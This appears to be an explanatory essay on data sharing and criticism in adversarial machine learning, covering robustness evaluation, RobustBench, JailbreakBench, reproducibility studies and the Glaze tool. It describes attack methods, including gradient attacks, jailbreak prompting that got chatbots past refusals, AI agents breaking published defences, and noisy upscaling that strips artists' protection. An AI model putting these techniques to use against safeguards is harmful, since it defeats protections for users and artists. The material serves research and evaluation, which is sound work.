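# Data sharing and public criticism in adversarial machine learning research: incentives and norms

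## What researchers share and how a defence is tested

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how to deliberately make machine learning models fail, and how to protect them from such attacks. Spam filters were an early target, and by 2004 researchers were studying how to get junk messages past them. In 2013 two research groups showed that neural networks for recognising images have a similar weakness, and image classifiers became the field's main test bed. Language models have since become targets too, as attackers write prompts that get chatbots to produce text their developers trained them to refuse.

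Researchers publish both attacks and defences. Those who propose a defence are the first to test it, in their own paper. Others can retest it only if they have enough material, and how much they need depends on the claim.

### Attacks, defences and threat models

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered on purpose, often slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini (2024) shows one in the blog post *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*. It is an altered 7 from MNIST, the usual collection of handwritten digits, which consists of small greyscale images. Each pixel is a number from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and none has changed by more than 0.3. A person still sees a 7 with some speckle, but a simple classifier reads it as a 0.

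Random speckle would rarely do this. The attacker computes it, usually from the model's gradient, which gives for each pixel the direction of change that makes the model's answer worse. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy moved every pixel one small step in that direction:

$$\eta = \epsilon \,\text{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y))$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the model's weights, $J$ a measure of how wrong the model's answer is, and $\epsilon$ the size of the step. A change too small to see altered the label that GoogLeNet, a strong image classifier of the time, gave to a photograph. Another network mislabelled 89.4% of images altered this way, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Later attacks take hundreds or thousands of smaller steps, bringing the image back inside the permitted range after each one.

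A defence is a method meant to protect a model, its training data or its users against a stated kind of attack. For images, most designers train the model on adversarial examples, add a detector that rejects suspicious inputs, or clean each image before the model processes it.

A defence's threat model defines the kind of attack it is meant to resist by specifying what the attacker knows, can change and wants. For the digit reader, the authors might assume an attacker who knows the whole system, can shift each pixel by up to 0.3 and wants any wrong label. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, treats the threat model as part of the defence itself, because without one no experiment could contradict the authors' claim. Critics break a defence by showing that it fails under the threat model its authors claimed. If the authors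 claimed safety only against small changes to pixels, someone who fools the digit reader by rotating the 7 has learned something useful about it but has not broken it.

The guide follows Kerckhoffs' principle, an old rule of cryptography that defenders should assume the attacker knows how the system works. Defenders may keep a small secret, such as a random number drawn afresh for each input, if they can replace it easily and nobody can work it out by querying the model. The design itself does not meet these conditions, so a defence that stops working once its code is public was never safe under the usual assumption.

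### Robust accuracy

Ordinary accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under every change the threat model allows. For a classifier $f$, test images $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with correct labels $y_1, \dots, y_n$, and a set $\Delta$ of permitted changes, it is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{\delta \in \Delta}\ \mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\right]$$

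where the bracket counts 1 if the label is right and 0 if it is wrong. The minimum makes the measure strict. If a million permitted changes leave the 7 a 7 and a single one turns it into a 0, that image counts as lost.

Testers cannot try every possible change to an image, and exact calculation is feasible only for small models. They therefore run attacks and count the images the model still classifies correctly. Suppose a model gets 95 of 100 images right and an attack then fools it on 40 of those. Its robust accuracy is at most 55%, and it may be far lower, since a better attack might have fooled it on all 95. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) stress in *RobustBench*, a public ranking of defended image models, that such results are upper bounds. Mathematical proofs can give a lower bound for some models, though it is often far below the likely true value.

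Even good defences are much less accurate under attack than on ordinary images. In 2021 the model at the top of the *RobustBench* ranking for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, got 92.23% of ordinary test images right. The best attacks that changed each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255 cut that to 66.56%.

### A check that needs only the paper

Arithmetic alone can disprove some robustness claims. Suppose researchers report that a digit classifier has 60% robust accuracy against an attacker who may change each pixel by up to 0.5, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The attacker can set any pixel to 0.5, and so can turn every test image into the same grey square. The classifier can't tell which digit the square came from, so if the ten digits are equally common in the test set, its robust accuracy can't exceed 10%.

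The attacker now submits that square every time. The model has to give it some label, say 3, which is right only for the images that started out as 3s. With ten digits in roughly equal numbers, that is about 10% of the test set. A model that guesses afresh each time does no better on average. This limit holds for every model, whatever its design or training, so a claim well above 10% must come from a faulty test. The 2019 guide includes this rule, yet a defence paper accepted for the 2024 IEEE S&P, a leading computer security conference, reported over 60% at this setting.

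A reader can run other checks on the reported numbers. Accuracy under attack cannot exceed accuracy without one, because the attacker may leave the image unchanged. An attacker allowed to change the image more should never do worse than one allowed to change it less, and one who knows the whole model should do at least as well as one who can only query it. If the results break any of these rules, the attack was badly run. Passing these checks proves little, however. Carlini and colleagues warn that there are probably useless defences that would pass every item on their list.

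### Why other claims need code and weights

It is mathematically possible for a model to keep 60% accuracy on inputs changed by up to 0.3. Testing such a claim requires attacking the model, but the model may score 60% either because the defence is strong or because the attack is weak.

Thermometer encoding, a defence presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2018, turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 on a ten-level scale becomes 1111110000. Because the row changes in jumps, it has no slope for a gradient attack to follow. The designers built a special attack for such inputs, trained the model against it, and measured 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when pixel values could change by up to 0.031. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) reproduced the 80% in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They then attacked the model by using the encoding to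 compute its answer but replacing it with a smooth ramp to compute the gradient, and accuracy fell to 30%. A model without the encoding, trained against attacks in the ordinary way, kept 47%, so the encoding had made the model less robust.

In the original paper, altered images made on a different model cut accuracy to 67%, even though attackers with full knowledge of the model had cut it only to 80%. A reader could have suspected from this that the test was flawed, but would have needed a working copy of the model to show that accuracy could fall to 30%.

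Athalye and colleagues carried out an adaptive attack, meaning one designed for a particular defence by someone who knows how that defence works. They also point out that an attacker needs only one method that succeeds, whereas the defender has to show that none can.

Researchers who test their defences with adaptive attacks can still overestimate how robust those defences are. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defences from the main machine learning conferences, nearly all of which the designers had tested with adaptive attacks. They read each paper and its source code for likely weak points, then built the simplest attack that exploited them. The new attacks substantially lowered the accuracy of every defence, though no single attack strategy worked on all thirteen.

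Standard test suites take less work. In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), Croce and Hein combined four different attacks into AutoAttack, which an outsider can run on a released model without tuning anything. For almost all the models in *RobustBench*, it measures a lower accuracy than originally reported. But it works reliably only on models with usable gradients and no randomness, and Croce and colleagues exclude most others from the *RobustBench* ranking for that reason. A good AutoAttack result is therefore not enough to show that an unusual defence works.

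The same gap appears in work on AI agents that read web pages for a user. The experiments in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) include two low-compute ways of cleaning the images on web-shop pages, compressing them and adding random noise. Both looked robust against an attacker who did not know about the cleaning, but an attack designed to work through it removed most of that robustness.

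Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, but that conclusion is now dated. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) gave AI agents a defence's paper and code and asked them for altered images that fool it. In its final version, the strongest combination of agents broke 37% of real research defences and 87% of simplified ones written as exercises. Those agents ran on models from mid-2025 or earlier, so agents can probably do much better now. They still have much less to work with when a defence's code isn't public.

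### What each artefact allows an outsider to check

Artefacts are the code, trained models, datasets and logs that researchers used to produce a paper's results. Attack data are datasets of recorded inputs that made a model fail. Each type of artefact supports only some checks.

| Shared item | What an outsider can check | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | Whether the claim is precise enough to test, whether it is possible, whether the authors' own numbers agree | The true robust accuracy |
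| Code | Whether the authors ran the method they describe, and whether their test has bugs | The exact numbers, if retraining yields a different model |
| Trained weights | The reported accuracy on the same model, and its accuracy under new attacks | Whether the training method works a second time |
| Training data | Whether retraining repeats the result, whether test items leaked into training, claims about privacy | Resistance to attacks nobody has tried |
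| Attack data | Whether each input stays within the threat model and does fool the model | How the model handles inputs nobody recorded |
| Logs | What the testers tried, with which settings, and how often they failed | What a tester with other ideas would find |

A paper that proposes a defence needs to state its claim completely. Athalye and colleagues give the example of 90% accuracy, for pixel changes of up to 0.031, against an attacker with full access. If any of these parts is missing, a critic doesn't know what would count as breaking the defence.

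Code settles what the paper leaves vague, and without it researchers may have to rebuild a defence before they can test it. Only four of the nine defences that Athalye and colleagues examined in 2018 had complete public code, and thermometer encoding was not among them. Rebuilding defences took the team five times as long as attacking them. By 2020 Tramèr and colleagues could get the code for all thirteen defences they examined, though sometimes only by asking. Public code does not always run. For their benchmark for AI agents, Carlini and colleagues picked 211 varied defence papers with public code and got 46 to work after a few hours' effort on each. Old software libraries and missing instructions explained most of the failures, and the team did not take them as evidence of wrong results. *Auto-ART* (2026), a survey of robustness testing, uses a three-mark scale for reproducibility, in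 which code with thin documentation gets the lowest mark and the top mark requires code, data and configuration files.

Sharing weights matters most when training is expensive, and they need to be the weights that produced the published results, since a retrained model may behave differently. Outsiders usually have neither the weights nor the training data for commercial language models. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Position*, a paper on the field's move to such models, that companies also update them without notice. A researcher who repeats last month's attack and sees it fail cannot tell whether the first report was wrong or the company has changed the model.

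Attack data make it easy to verify that an attack on a defence works. A researcher can subtract the original image from the altered one, confirm that no pixel changed by more than the allowed amount, and run the model. Tramèr and colleagues offered code or adversarial examples to the designers of all thirteen defences so that they could do this, and all but one team, which never replied, accepted that the attacks worked. The check is less exact for chatbots, because someone has to judge whether the answer was harmful. Old attack data cannot show that a new defence is sound, because a filter that stops every prompt in a public collection may stop few others.

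Researchers publish logs less often. *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, a web page that accompanies the work on AI agents, has a record for each pairing of defence and attacking model, including the failed attempts. Readers can use these records to see whether a defence withstood a serious attack or a botched one.

### The cost of sharing and the handling of failure

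Researchers who share a defence have to write the installation guide and upload the weights, while the people who benefit are mostly readers, rivals and sometimes real attackers. Two questions run through debates about openness in the field. The first is who bears the burden of sharing and whether they get anything back for it. The second is how researchers should discuss failure in public, including whether to name the work that failed, whether to publish a refutation (a paper or post whose main purpose is to show that an earlier published claim is wrong), and how long to wait when people already depend on the system.

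A published robust accuracy figure is an upper bound, so a valid test by an outsider can confirm or lower it but never raise it. Authors who release their model's weights give outsiders a chance to lower the figure, which would probably stand if they withheld the weights.

Researchers also gain little by finding flaws in their own defences. In *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, Carlini (2020) describes someone who has spent six months building a defence. If that person attacks it seriously and breaks it, they have no paper, because conferences do not accept negative results. Carlini does not think anyone plans a weak test, but strong attacks take time and no one demands them. Serious testing therefore falls to outsiders, who need code and other materials from the person with the most to lose from the result. If a published break does lasting harm to a researcher's reputation,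 it is prudent for them to keep the code private, and critics can then refute only the few claims that can be tested from the paper alone. If nobody publishes breaks, the original result goes uncorrected even when the code is public.

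## The case for releasing code, models and data

Researchers who keep their code private protect their published results from outside scrutiny. Advocates of release argue that results protected this way deserve little trust, and that secrecy does little to make a defence safe. They add that outsiders who can download a working defence can attack it without first rebuilding it.

### Why outside testing counts

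Designers can report that their own attacks on a defence failed, but this is weak evidence that the defence works. In their 2019 guide, Carlini and colleagues explain that attacks very often fail because someone applied them badly, and that people who have put great effort into a defence easily mistake this for success. They quote the physicist Richard Feynman's warning that "you are the easiest person to fool". They recommend letting others check the work, and call the release of full source code and trained models "one of the most useful methods for ensuring the eventual correctness of an evaluation". The word "eventual" implies that even careful authors will make mistakes, which somebody else may have to find. Athalye and colleagues had also recommended releasing code and models a year earlier.

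Outside testing can also make a claim more believable. In 2017 Aleksander Mądry and colleagues at MIT published a way of training classifiers on adversarial examples, and researchers now routinely try new attacks on the models Mądry's team released. Croce and colleagues report that by 2021 the two strongest attacks on the CIFAR-10 model differed by only 0.03 percentage points in the accuracy they left, and the third was 0.04 points behind. Any such figure is still an upper bound on the model's accuracy under attack, but when competing teams get such similar results, the true value is probably close. Mądry's team could not have produced that evidence alone. Croce and colleagues warn, however, that some attacks may by now be tuned to the few models that everyone uses.

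### Kerckhoffs's principle

The argument against secrecy comes from cryptography. In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher system should stay secure even if the enemy obtains it, so long as the key stays secret. Soldiers lose manuals and spies copy them, and an army can change a key overnight but can't quickly replace a whole system. Cryptographers now routinely publish their algorithms, and they criticize protection that depends on hiding the design as "security through obscurity".

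Carlini and colleagues apply the principle even where attackers can only query the model. They allow a defence to keep a small secret, but some candidates do not qualify. If a defence adds the same list of random numbers to every output, an attacker who knows what one output should have been can subtract it from the output they received and recover the list. Trained weights are also a poor secret, because the owner can't replace them after a leak without paying to retrain the model.

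The principle covers only what defenders should assume when they run their tests. A team could follow it by giving its own testers full access and reporting the result, without publishing any files. The case for release also assumes that publication gives attackers nothing the team has not already conceded. If a paper claims 60% accuracy against attackers who know the whole system, that claim already covers attackers who download it. Authors who expect the defence to weaken once the code is out are making a narrower claim, that it holds while attackers don't know the system, and they should say so in the paper. This reasoning is sound for a research prototype that protects nobody yet. It is less convincing for a product in use, whose owner may need only the narrower claim.

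### What the guidelines ask authors to release

The 2019 guide recommends that authors release their complete source code, the trained weights, installation instructions that list every dependency, and a one-line script that classifies a single input with the whole defence. Authors who invent a new attack should release its code as well.

Carlini and colleagues want researchers who propose defences to release their code, the model weights behind their published results, and a script that classifies a single image. The code is the definitive description of the method, because a conference paper of about eight pages rarely has room for every detail. The weights help because some researchers can't afford to train the model themselves. The script helps because designers usually write code that gets through a whole test set as fast as possible, whereas a critic needs a simple, correct way to run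 the defence on one image. Without it, a critic may attack only part of the defence by mistake.

Authors can do more to keep a release usable. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026), a review of methods in security research, lists a practical minimum for new studies, which covers exact software versions, random seeds, and either the exact data split or a script that recreates it. The review treats these commitments as separate, so a team that can't publish its company's data can still publish its code.

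Working code can save critics time. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding defences as attacking them. At that ratio, working code cuts a six-week job to one week. Rebuilding also introduces errors. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) report that public software libraries often contain rewritten versions of published attacks that nobody checked against the original code, and that some have unnoticed bugs or perform worse than the originals. A defence can then look robust because it was tested against a faulty copy of an attack. If critics break their own reconstruction of a defence, its designers can reply that the reconstruction was wrong.

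### How RobustBench works

When researchers release a model on their own, testing is left to anyone who takes an interest. The team that runs RobustBench tests every submitted image model itself, using the same attack, and publishes the scores as a ranking.

To get a place on the leaderboard, authors fill in a form on the project's code page, point to a public paper and supply their model's weights. They can add the weights to a public collection called the Model Zoo, from which anyone can load a model with a line or two of code, or email them privately, in which case only the scores appear. Croce and colleagues will temporarily list a model without weights if its authors have run the standard attack themselves, but they mark the score as unverified and may delete it if the weights never arrive. They reject models that have unusable gradients, give random answers or run an optimisation procedure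 while classifying.

The team then runs AutoAttack, which applies four attacks in turn, each only to the images that the model still classifies correctly. The first two are versions of a gradient attack that takes many small steps and adjusts their size automatically, and they differ in how they measure the model's error. The third searches for the smallest change that pushes an image into a chosen wrong class. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradient and only queries the model. An image counts towards robust accuracy if the model still classifies it correctly after all four attacks.

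In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counted 186 robust models in four of the rankings. The two CIFAR-10 rankings, which limit changes to the images in different ways, have 98 and 20 models. The ranking for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes, has 38, and the one for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, has 30. The same four rankings held 101 models in 2021. Since then, the best AutoAttack score in the main CIFAR-10 ranking has risen from 66.58% to 75.28%. Growth has probably slowed, since the newest CIFAR-10 models in Bunzel's count date from 2024.

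The collection also lets people investigate questions that the models' designers never asked. In a demonstration for new users, Croce and colleagues test four models from the Model Zoo on 1,000 photographs with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary model classifies 74.4% correctly, while the three robust ones classify between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly, although robust training helps on average across other kinds of image damage. Bunzel used the public scores to compare accuracy on unaltered images and found that robust models in the main CIFAR-10 ranking are on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate than ordinary models of the same or a similar design.

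### What the standard attack misses

AutoAttack can overestimate robustness even on a model that meets the entry rules. One defence had a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%, which AutoAttack cut to 18.50%. Croce and colleagues noticed that Square Attack had fooled the model on many images where the gradient attacks had failed, a sign that the gradients were misleading. They ran Square Attack again with 30 random starts instead of one, and accuracy fell to 7.40%. AutoAttack now gives a warning when Square Attack lowers the score by more than 0.2 points.

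The ranking also has a separate column for the lowest accuracy anyone has measured, which can change the order at the top. The model with 75.28% under AutoAttack appears at 73.10% in the project's own list, behind another model at 73.71%. The lower figure presumably comes from someone else's stronger attack.

Each ranking also uses only one kind of limit on how far an attacker may change an image. *Auto-ART* tested ten models from the main CIFAR-10 ranking under several kinds of limit and found a worst-case gap of 23.5 percentage points on average. A high place in one ranking is therefore poor evidence that a model is safe against an attacker who alters images in another way.

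Other critics think the test is too harsh. According to *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021), AutoAttack changes images so much at the usual CIFAR-10 setting that even simple detectors catch almost all of them, so these attacks would rarely succeed in practice. That is a fair point about systems that can reject suspicious inputs, but AutoAttack doesn't try to evade detectors. An attacker who knew about the detector would try to fool it too, and Carlini and colleagues call tests against attackers who don't adapt to the defence "of very limited utility".

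### How JailbreakBench works

Research on attacking chatbots has often left out the jailbreaks, the prompts that get a model past its training to refuse. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) complained in *JailbreakBench* that many researchers withheld their prompts, kept their code closed, or attacked commercial models that later changed. Outsiders could not check or compare the reported success rates. The team built a public collection and ranking, and the JailbreakBench site states that attack data are "explicitly required for submissions".

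Someone submitting a new attack to JailbreakBench starts with a list of 100 harmful requests, such as writing a phishing email. They look for a prompt that works for each request on each of two models with public weights, Vicuna-13B and Llama-2-7B, for up to 200 prompts in all. The instructions let them leave some prompts blank. A supplied program sends the prompts to the models and passes each answer to another model, Llama-3-70B, which judges whether the jailbreak worked. The submitter then uploads the prompts and results, along with the method's settings and the kind of model access it needs. The maintainers may check the prompts by hand for jailbreaks wrongly judged successful.

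People who submit a defence also contribute its code. Because a chatbot that refuses everything is safe but useless, the maintainers flag any defence that makes a model refuse more than 90% of a matching set of 100 harmless requests.

Attack scores depend heavily on the judge. Chao and colleagues compared six candidate judges with the majority vote of three human experts on 300 examples. Llama-3-70B agreed with the experts on 90.7% of them, GPT-4 on 90.3%, and a simple search for set phrases on 56.0%. They chose Llama-3-70B partly because its weights are public, so no company can change the judge without notice. It still disagrees with the experts in about one case in eleven, so small differences between attacks mean little.

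At publication, the collection held prompts from four attacks, tested on four models, along with five defences. Even at that size, it corrected a false impression of Llama-2's safety. Two well-known automated attacks succeeded on only 0% and 3% of the requests to that model, and a popular hand-written prompt succeeded on none, so a team that had tried only those three would have thought it nearly safe. The fourth attack, which combines a hand-written template with random search, succeeded on 90%.

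The defence scores are weaker evidence than those in RobustBench because Chao and colleagues replayed prompts written for undefended models, whereas the RobustBench team attacks each submitted model directly. A filter that blocks unnatural-looking text cut one attack's success rate on Vicuna from 80% to 3%, but cut the random-search attack's rate only from 89% to 88%. They note that such replays give only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve, because nobody designed the prompts to get past the defence. The benchmark also covers only text, and attackers may not alter the system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before the user's message.

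### How much researchers share

Most researchers in the field have not released enough to make this kind of checking possible. In the most thorough count, *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility*, Olszewski, Lu and colleagues (2023) examined 744 papers from the four leading security conferences between 2013 and 2022. They included every paper they found that reported the performance of a machine learning model its authors had trained, so the sample contains many malware detectors and similar tools as well as attacks on models and defences.

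Two reviewers assessed each paper and searched the web for any code it did not link to. The team then tried to run everything it found, following the authors' instructions and allowing up to an hour for repairs and ten hours for training. A result counted as reproduced if it came within 5% of the published figure. The work took about eight person-years.

| Outcome | Share |
|---|---|
| Papers with code available | 40% of 744 |
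| Code that did not run | 56% of the 298 available |
| Code that ran and gave the published results | 20% of the 298 available |
| Code that came with a trained model | 17% of the 298 available |

By these figures, outsiders could reproduce the results of about 8% of all the papers. Most of the remaining code ran but lacked files, settings or usable output. One program, from a paper that claimed a performance gain, printed only "DONE!". About a third of the teams had collected their own data and not released it, and 90% of those teams gave no reason.

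The one-hour limit probably makes the picture look worse than it is, since someone determined to test a particular defence would spend longer. Old code also stops working as software libraries change. However, Olszewski and colleagues always kept the most favourable result they got, which makes the picture look better.

Newer counts suggest that sharing has become more common. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) obtained code for 1,388 (61%) of the 2,268 papers it had records of from the same four conferences between 2023 and 2025. Those papers cover all of computer security, so this study is not directly comparable with the earlier one. Chen (2026), in *From Runnable to Verifiable*, found public artefacts for 59 (57%) of 104 papers on using AI to confirm software vulnerabilities.

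Released code can run without showing that a paper's result is correct. Many of the artefacts that Chen studied contain a program that attacks vulnerable software and reports whether the attack worked. Chen tried 30 cases on patched software, and 20 still reported success. Similarly, re-running a defence's weak test only reproduces the same inflated figure. Athalye and colleagues reproduced the 80% accuracy of thermometer encoding before they broke it. The strongest reason to release a defence is therefore to let others attack it, and for that they need more than a script that reproduces the paper's figures.

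### How AI agents change the cost of checking

Until recently, only an expert with time to spare could carry out an adaptive attack. For *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini and colleagues first tried other teams' general coding agents, which broke none of the defences. They then built an agent that works in four stages, as a human attacker would. It gets the defence to classify an image, finds a way to compute a usable gradient, tries a single-step attack, and then repeats the attack in many small steps. In the first results, from March 2025, the strongest agent broke 18 of 24 defences written as exercises but only 9 of 51 in their original research code. In the final version, a combination of agents broke about twice that share of the research-code defences.

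Carlini and colleagues attribute the difference to the complications of real-world code. If they are right, a clear installation guide and a one-line script help an AI agent as much as they help a human critic. Image defences also suit agents because anyone can quickly check a claimed break, so a false claim does little harm. An agent's failure to break a defence is much weaker evidence that the defence is sound.

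Language models may also take over some of the routine checking. *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (2026) tests language-model tools that help reviewers assess released code. It measures the tools' performance against labels that Olszewski and colleagues had assigned by hand, which was possible because that team had published its data.

A release is more useful when it is easier to check. When an attack took an expert weeks, most public code probably never got a serious outside test. Now an agent can attack every new defence that comes with working code. Agents may also learn to rebuild a defence from the paper alone, which would make sharing code less important. But somebody would still have to pay for the training, and the result would be a different model from the one in the paper, so weights and training data would still be worth releasing.

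## Why researchers hold back code, models and data

Now that AI agents can attack any defence whose code is public, a published result is more likely to go unrefuted if its author keeps the code private. Many researchers also withhold material for reasons unrelated to criticism, such as lack of time or an employer's refusal.

### Openness attracts attacks

Critics choose defences they can run. *AutoAdvExBench* included only defence papers with public code, so a defence without it could not be among those its agents broke. If two teams publish equally weak defences and only one shares its code, readers who later compare their figures will probably think the team that withheld its code did better work.

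The team that shared its work bears this loss alone, although the whole field benefits from the correction. A doctoral student whose thesis rests on the defence can sensibly wait until after graduating to release the code. Security researchers seem to worry about exposure. When Olszewski (2024) presented the reproducibility study of 744 papers to colleagues in the field, an early slide read, "This is not a witch-hunt." Fear of a public break can keep code private even if such breaks rarely damage careers.

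Withholding code doesn't fully protect a defence from criticism, because critics can rebuild it, as Athalye and colleagues did with thermometer encoding. But less determined critics would probably have switched to a defence that was easier to test.

### Data that could still yield papers

Collecting data can take longer than analysing them, and one dataset may support several papers. Olszewski and colleagues describe a collection of 6,437 photos built by researchers studying pictures of people who did not know they were in them. Three people labelled the photos, and the creators put the collection online to encourage further work. A rival group with more computing power could then write the next paper without doing any of the labelling. The creators could expect a citation in return, which is worth much less than a second paper of their own.

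The risk does not deter everyone. Among the 744 papers, about as many teams had released the data they collected as had kept them.

### The work of a usable release

Research code usually works on one person's computer, for one purpose. To make it work elsewhere, the author has to remove private file paths, record software versions and write instructions. None of this adds to the paper, so many authors skip it. In 13% of the repositories that Olszewski and colleagues examined, the instruction file contained only a title. One repository had more than 70 files, no guidance, and a main program with every line disabled.

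Releases also need upkeep. Some of the code depended on a version of TensorFlow, a machine learning library, that can no longer be installed with the usual tool. Olszewski and colleagues remark that authors have no real incentive to maintain code once a conference has accepted the paper. Often nobody is left to do it because the grant has ended and the student who wrote the program has taken another job.

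Without upkeep, artefacts decay quickly. *Reproducibility in Applied Security Conferences* (Olszewski, Lu et al., 2025) looked for artefacts from 2,009 papers published between 2013 and 2023. It found them for 579 papers, along with 56 broken links, more than half of them in papers from the last four years. An official check does not prevent decay. The same study repeated the tests for 19 artefacts that reviewers at the USENIX Security conference had approved in 2022, and reached the same verdict on 15. Most of the differences came from changed software packages and files that only the reviewers could open. ISI's *Even verified cybersecurity research artifacts can be hard to reuse* (2026) describes a newer study of security artefacts with badges for reproduced results, which also found that they could be much easier for others to reuse.

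### What scientists say, and what happens when someone asks

Surveys of scientists in general also point to a lack of time and money. In a survey of 1,329 scientists, many of them in environmental research, published by Carol Tenopir and colleagues in 2011, 54% cited too little time as a reason for not making their data available online, and about 40% cited a lack of funding. These answers may be incomplete, because few respondents will admit they fear somebody will find a mistake.

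Other researchers have tested the common promise that data are "available on request" by asking for them. Jelte Wicherts and colleagues requested the data behind 141 papers in leading American psychology journals, whose rules obliged authors to share data with colleagues who wanted to check a result. After six months and more than 400 emails, 73% of the authors had not sent their data, the team reported in 2006. In 2022, Mirko Gabelica and colleagues tried the same with 1,792 medical and biological papers whose authors had said they were willing to share. Only 254 authors replied, and 122, about 7% of those contacted, supplied the data.

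In a later study, Wicherts and colleagues looked for signs that authors were hiding weak results. Authors had shared data for 21 of 49 psychology papers. The papers without shared data had weaker evidence and more errors in their reported statistics. This fits the idea that people withhold data that might embarrass them, but careless record-keeping could also explain both the errors and the missing data.

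These studies cover science in general, and nothing comparable exists for adversarial machine learning. The closest evidence comes from the reproducibility study, where 7% of the teams that withheld data cited sensitive material such as personal information, and 3% cited proprietary data. The rest gave no reason, so the study cannot show whether fear of criticism was common.

Requests may work better in security than in medicine or psychology. Tramèr and colleagues got all the code they asked for, though the researchers they asked probably knew that these well-known critics would publish either way. The 2025 follow-up team got access to most of the artefacts available only on request, although one contact address no longer existed. The team behind the original study was still waiting months later for answers to some of its requests.

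### Data that belong to other people

Some researchers have no right to publish the data they used. A malware detector, for example, has to be trained on harmless programs as well as malicious ones. Much of the harmless software is commercial, and its owners have not agreed to free copying. The malicious files are easier to share legally, but anyone who shares them is distributing working malware.

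In 2018 Hyrum Anderson and Phil Roth of the security company Endgame released a partial solution, the EMBER dataset. It covers 1.1 million Windows files and gives a list of measurements and a digital fingerprint for each one instead of the file itself. Outsiders can train a detector on the measurements, and those with access to a malware archive can use the fingerprint to look up the original file. The measurements alone are not enough for a realistic attack, because an attacker has to change a program so that it escapes detection and still runs. Changing only the measurements may describe a program that could not exist.

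Photographs of faces raise a privacy problem that withdrawing the data later cannot solve. In 2016 Microsoft published MS-Celeb-1M, about 10 million pictures of some 100,000 people, which its researchers had gathered from the web without asking them. The company withdrew the collection in 2019, but others had already copied it and kept sharing it.

Licences restrict the sharing of code too. Olszewski and colleagues could not republish the 298 programs they had tested because they did not own them. Instead, they released a spreadsheet containing their assessments and links to the programs, so outsiders can repeat the study only while the links work.

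### Models as trade secrets

A trade secret has legal protection only while its owner keeps it secret, so a company that publishes a model's weights gives up that protection for good. Employees who write papers about the model usually cannot make this decision themselves. Companies also have a security reason to refuse, because someone who downloads a spam filter's weights can test unlimited messages against it, and the company has no account to suspend.

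Only 6% of the papers in the reproducibility study had authors from industry, too few for Olszewski and colleagues to say whether companies share less than universities. They accept intellectual property and private data as legitimate reasons to withhold artefacts, and ask how the field should judge papers that withhold them. Even when secrecy is justified, readers of such a paper have to rely on the authors' own tests.

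### Why Glaze is closed

The University of Chicago team that released Glaze in March 2023 withholds its code to protect the artists who use it. Glaze helps artists guard against style mimicry, in which a forger takes an existing image generator such as Stable Diffusion and fine-tunes it (continues its training) on a few of an artist's pictures so that it produces new ones in that artist's style. Before posting a picture, the artist uses Glaze to alter it slightly, turning it into an adversarial example. A person sees little difference, but the model may process a realistic charcoal portrait as an abstract painting in the manner of Jackson Pollock, so the forger's model learns the wrong style.

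Glaze's designers tested the tool with 1,156 artists for *Glaze* (2023), and over 93% judged it effective. NightShade, a tool from the same laboratory, alters pictures so that they corrupt the training of models that learn from them. By 2025, the two tools together had been downloaded almost nine million times, according to the University of Cambridge.

Glaze is free, but the team distributes it only as a finished application. Project leader Ben Zhao writes on the Glaze website that the team kept the code closed "to raise the bar for adaptive attacks" and has no interest in profit. The team also warns there that a future algorithm could expose pictures that artists have already protected, and describes the tool as a help until the law catches up. The team does not claim that Glaze will hold against every expert, but many artists may still benefit if secrecy only makes forgery slower and more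 expensive.

### What outsiders could test

In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth. They ran the original code for Mist and Anti-DreamBooth. For Glaze, whose team was unable to share a codebase, they used the Windows application, version 1.1.1, at its strongest setting. They could run any picture through it and study the result, but they could not read or change the program that computed the alteration.

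The Glaze team did share the fine-tuning script from its own evaluation, which helped explain an unexpected result. When Hönig and colleagues used an ordinary public script and made no attempt to get round Glaze, it protected pictures much less well than its designers had reported. The two scripts differed only in details such as the software library, the model and the training settings, but that was enough to weaken the protection, and artists cannot choose which script a forger will use.

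Hönig and colleagues then tried four ways of getting round the tools. The best, noisy upscaling, is a simple change to an attack the Glaze team had already tested, in which a forger compresses a picture and then enlarges it with an AI upscaler. Because the upscaler had been trained on pictures with random noise, Hönig and colleagues added noise instead of compressing the picture. The upscaler then removed the noise and much of the protection.

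To measure success, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 18 pictures by each of ten artists, five historical and five contemporary. They generated images for ten prompts, once from protected pictures and once from unprotected ones. For each pair, five paid annotators chose the image that looked better, and in a separate study the one that matched the artist's style better. For each artist and method, the success rate is

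$$\frac{1}{10 \cdot 5}\sum_{p=1}^{10}\sum_{a=1}^{5}\mathbf{1}\left[\text{annotator } a \text{ prefers the forgery from protected art for prompt } p\right]$$

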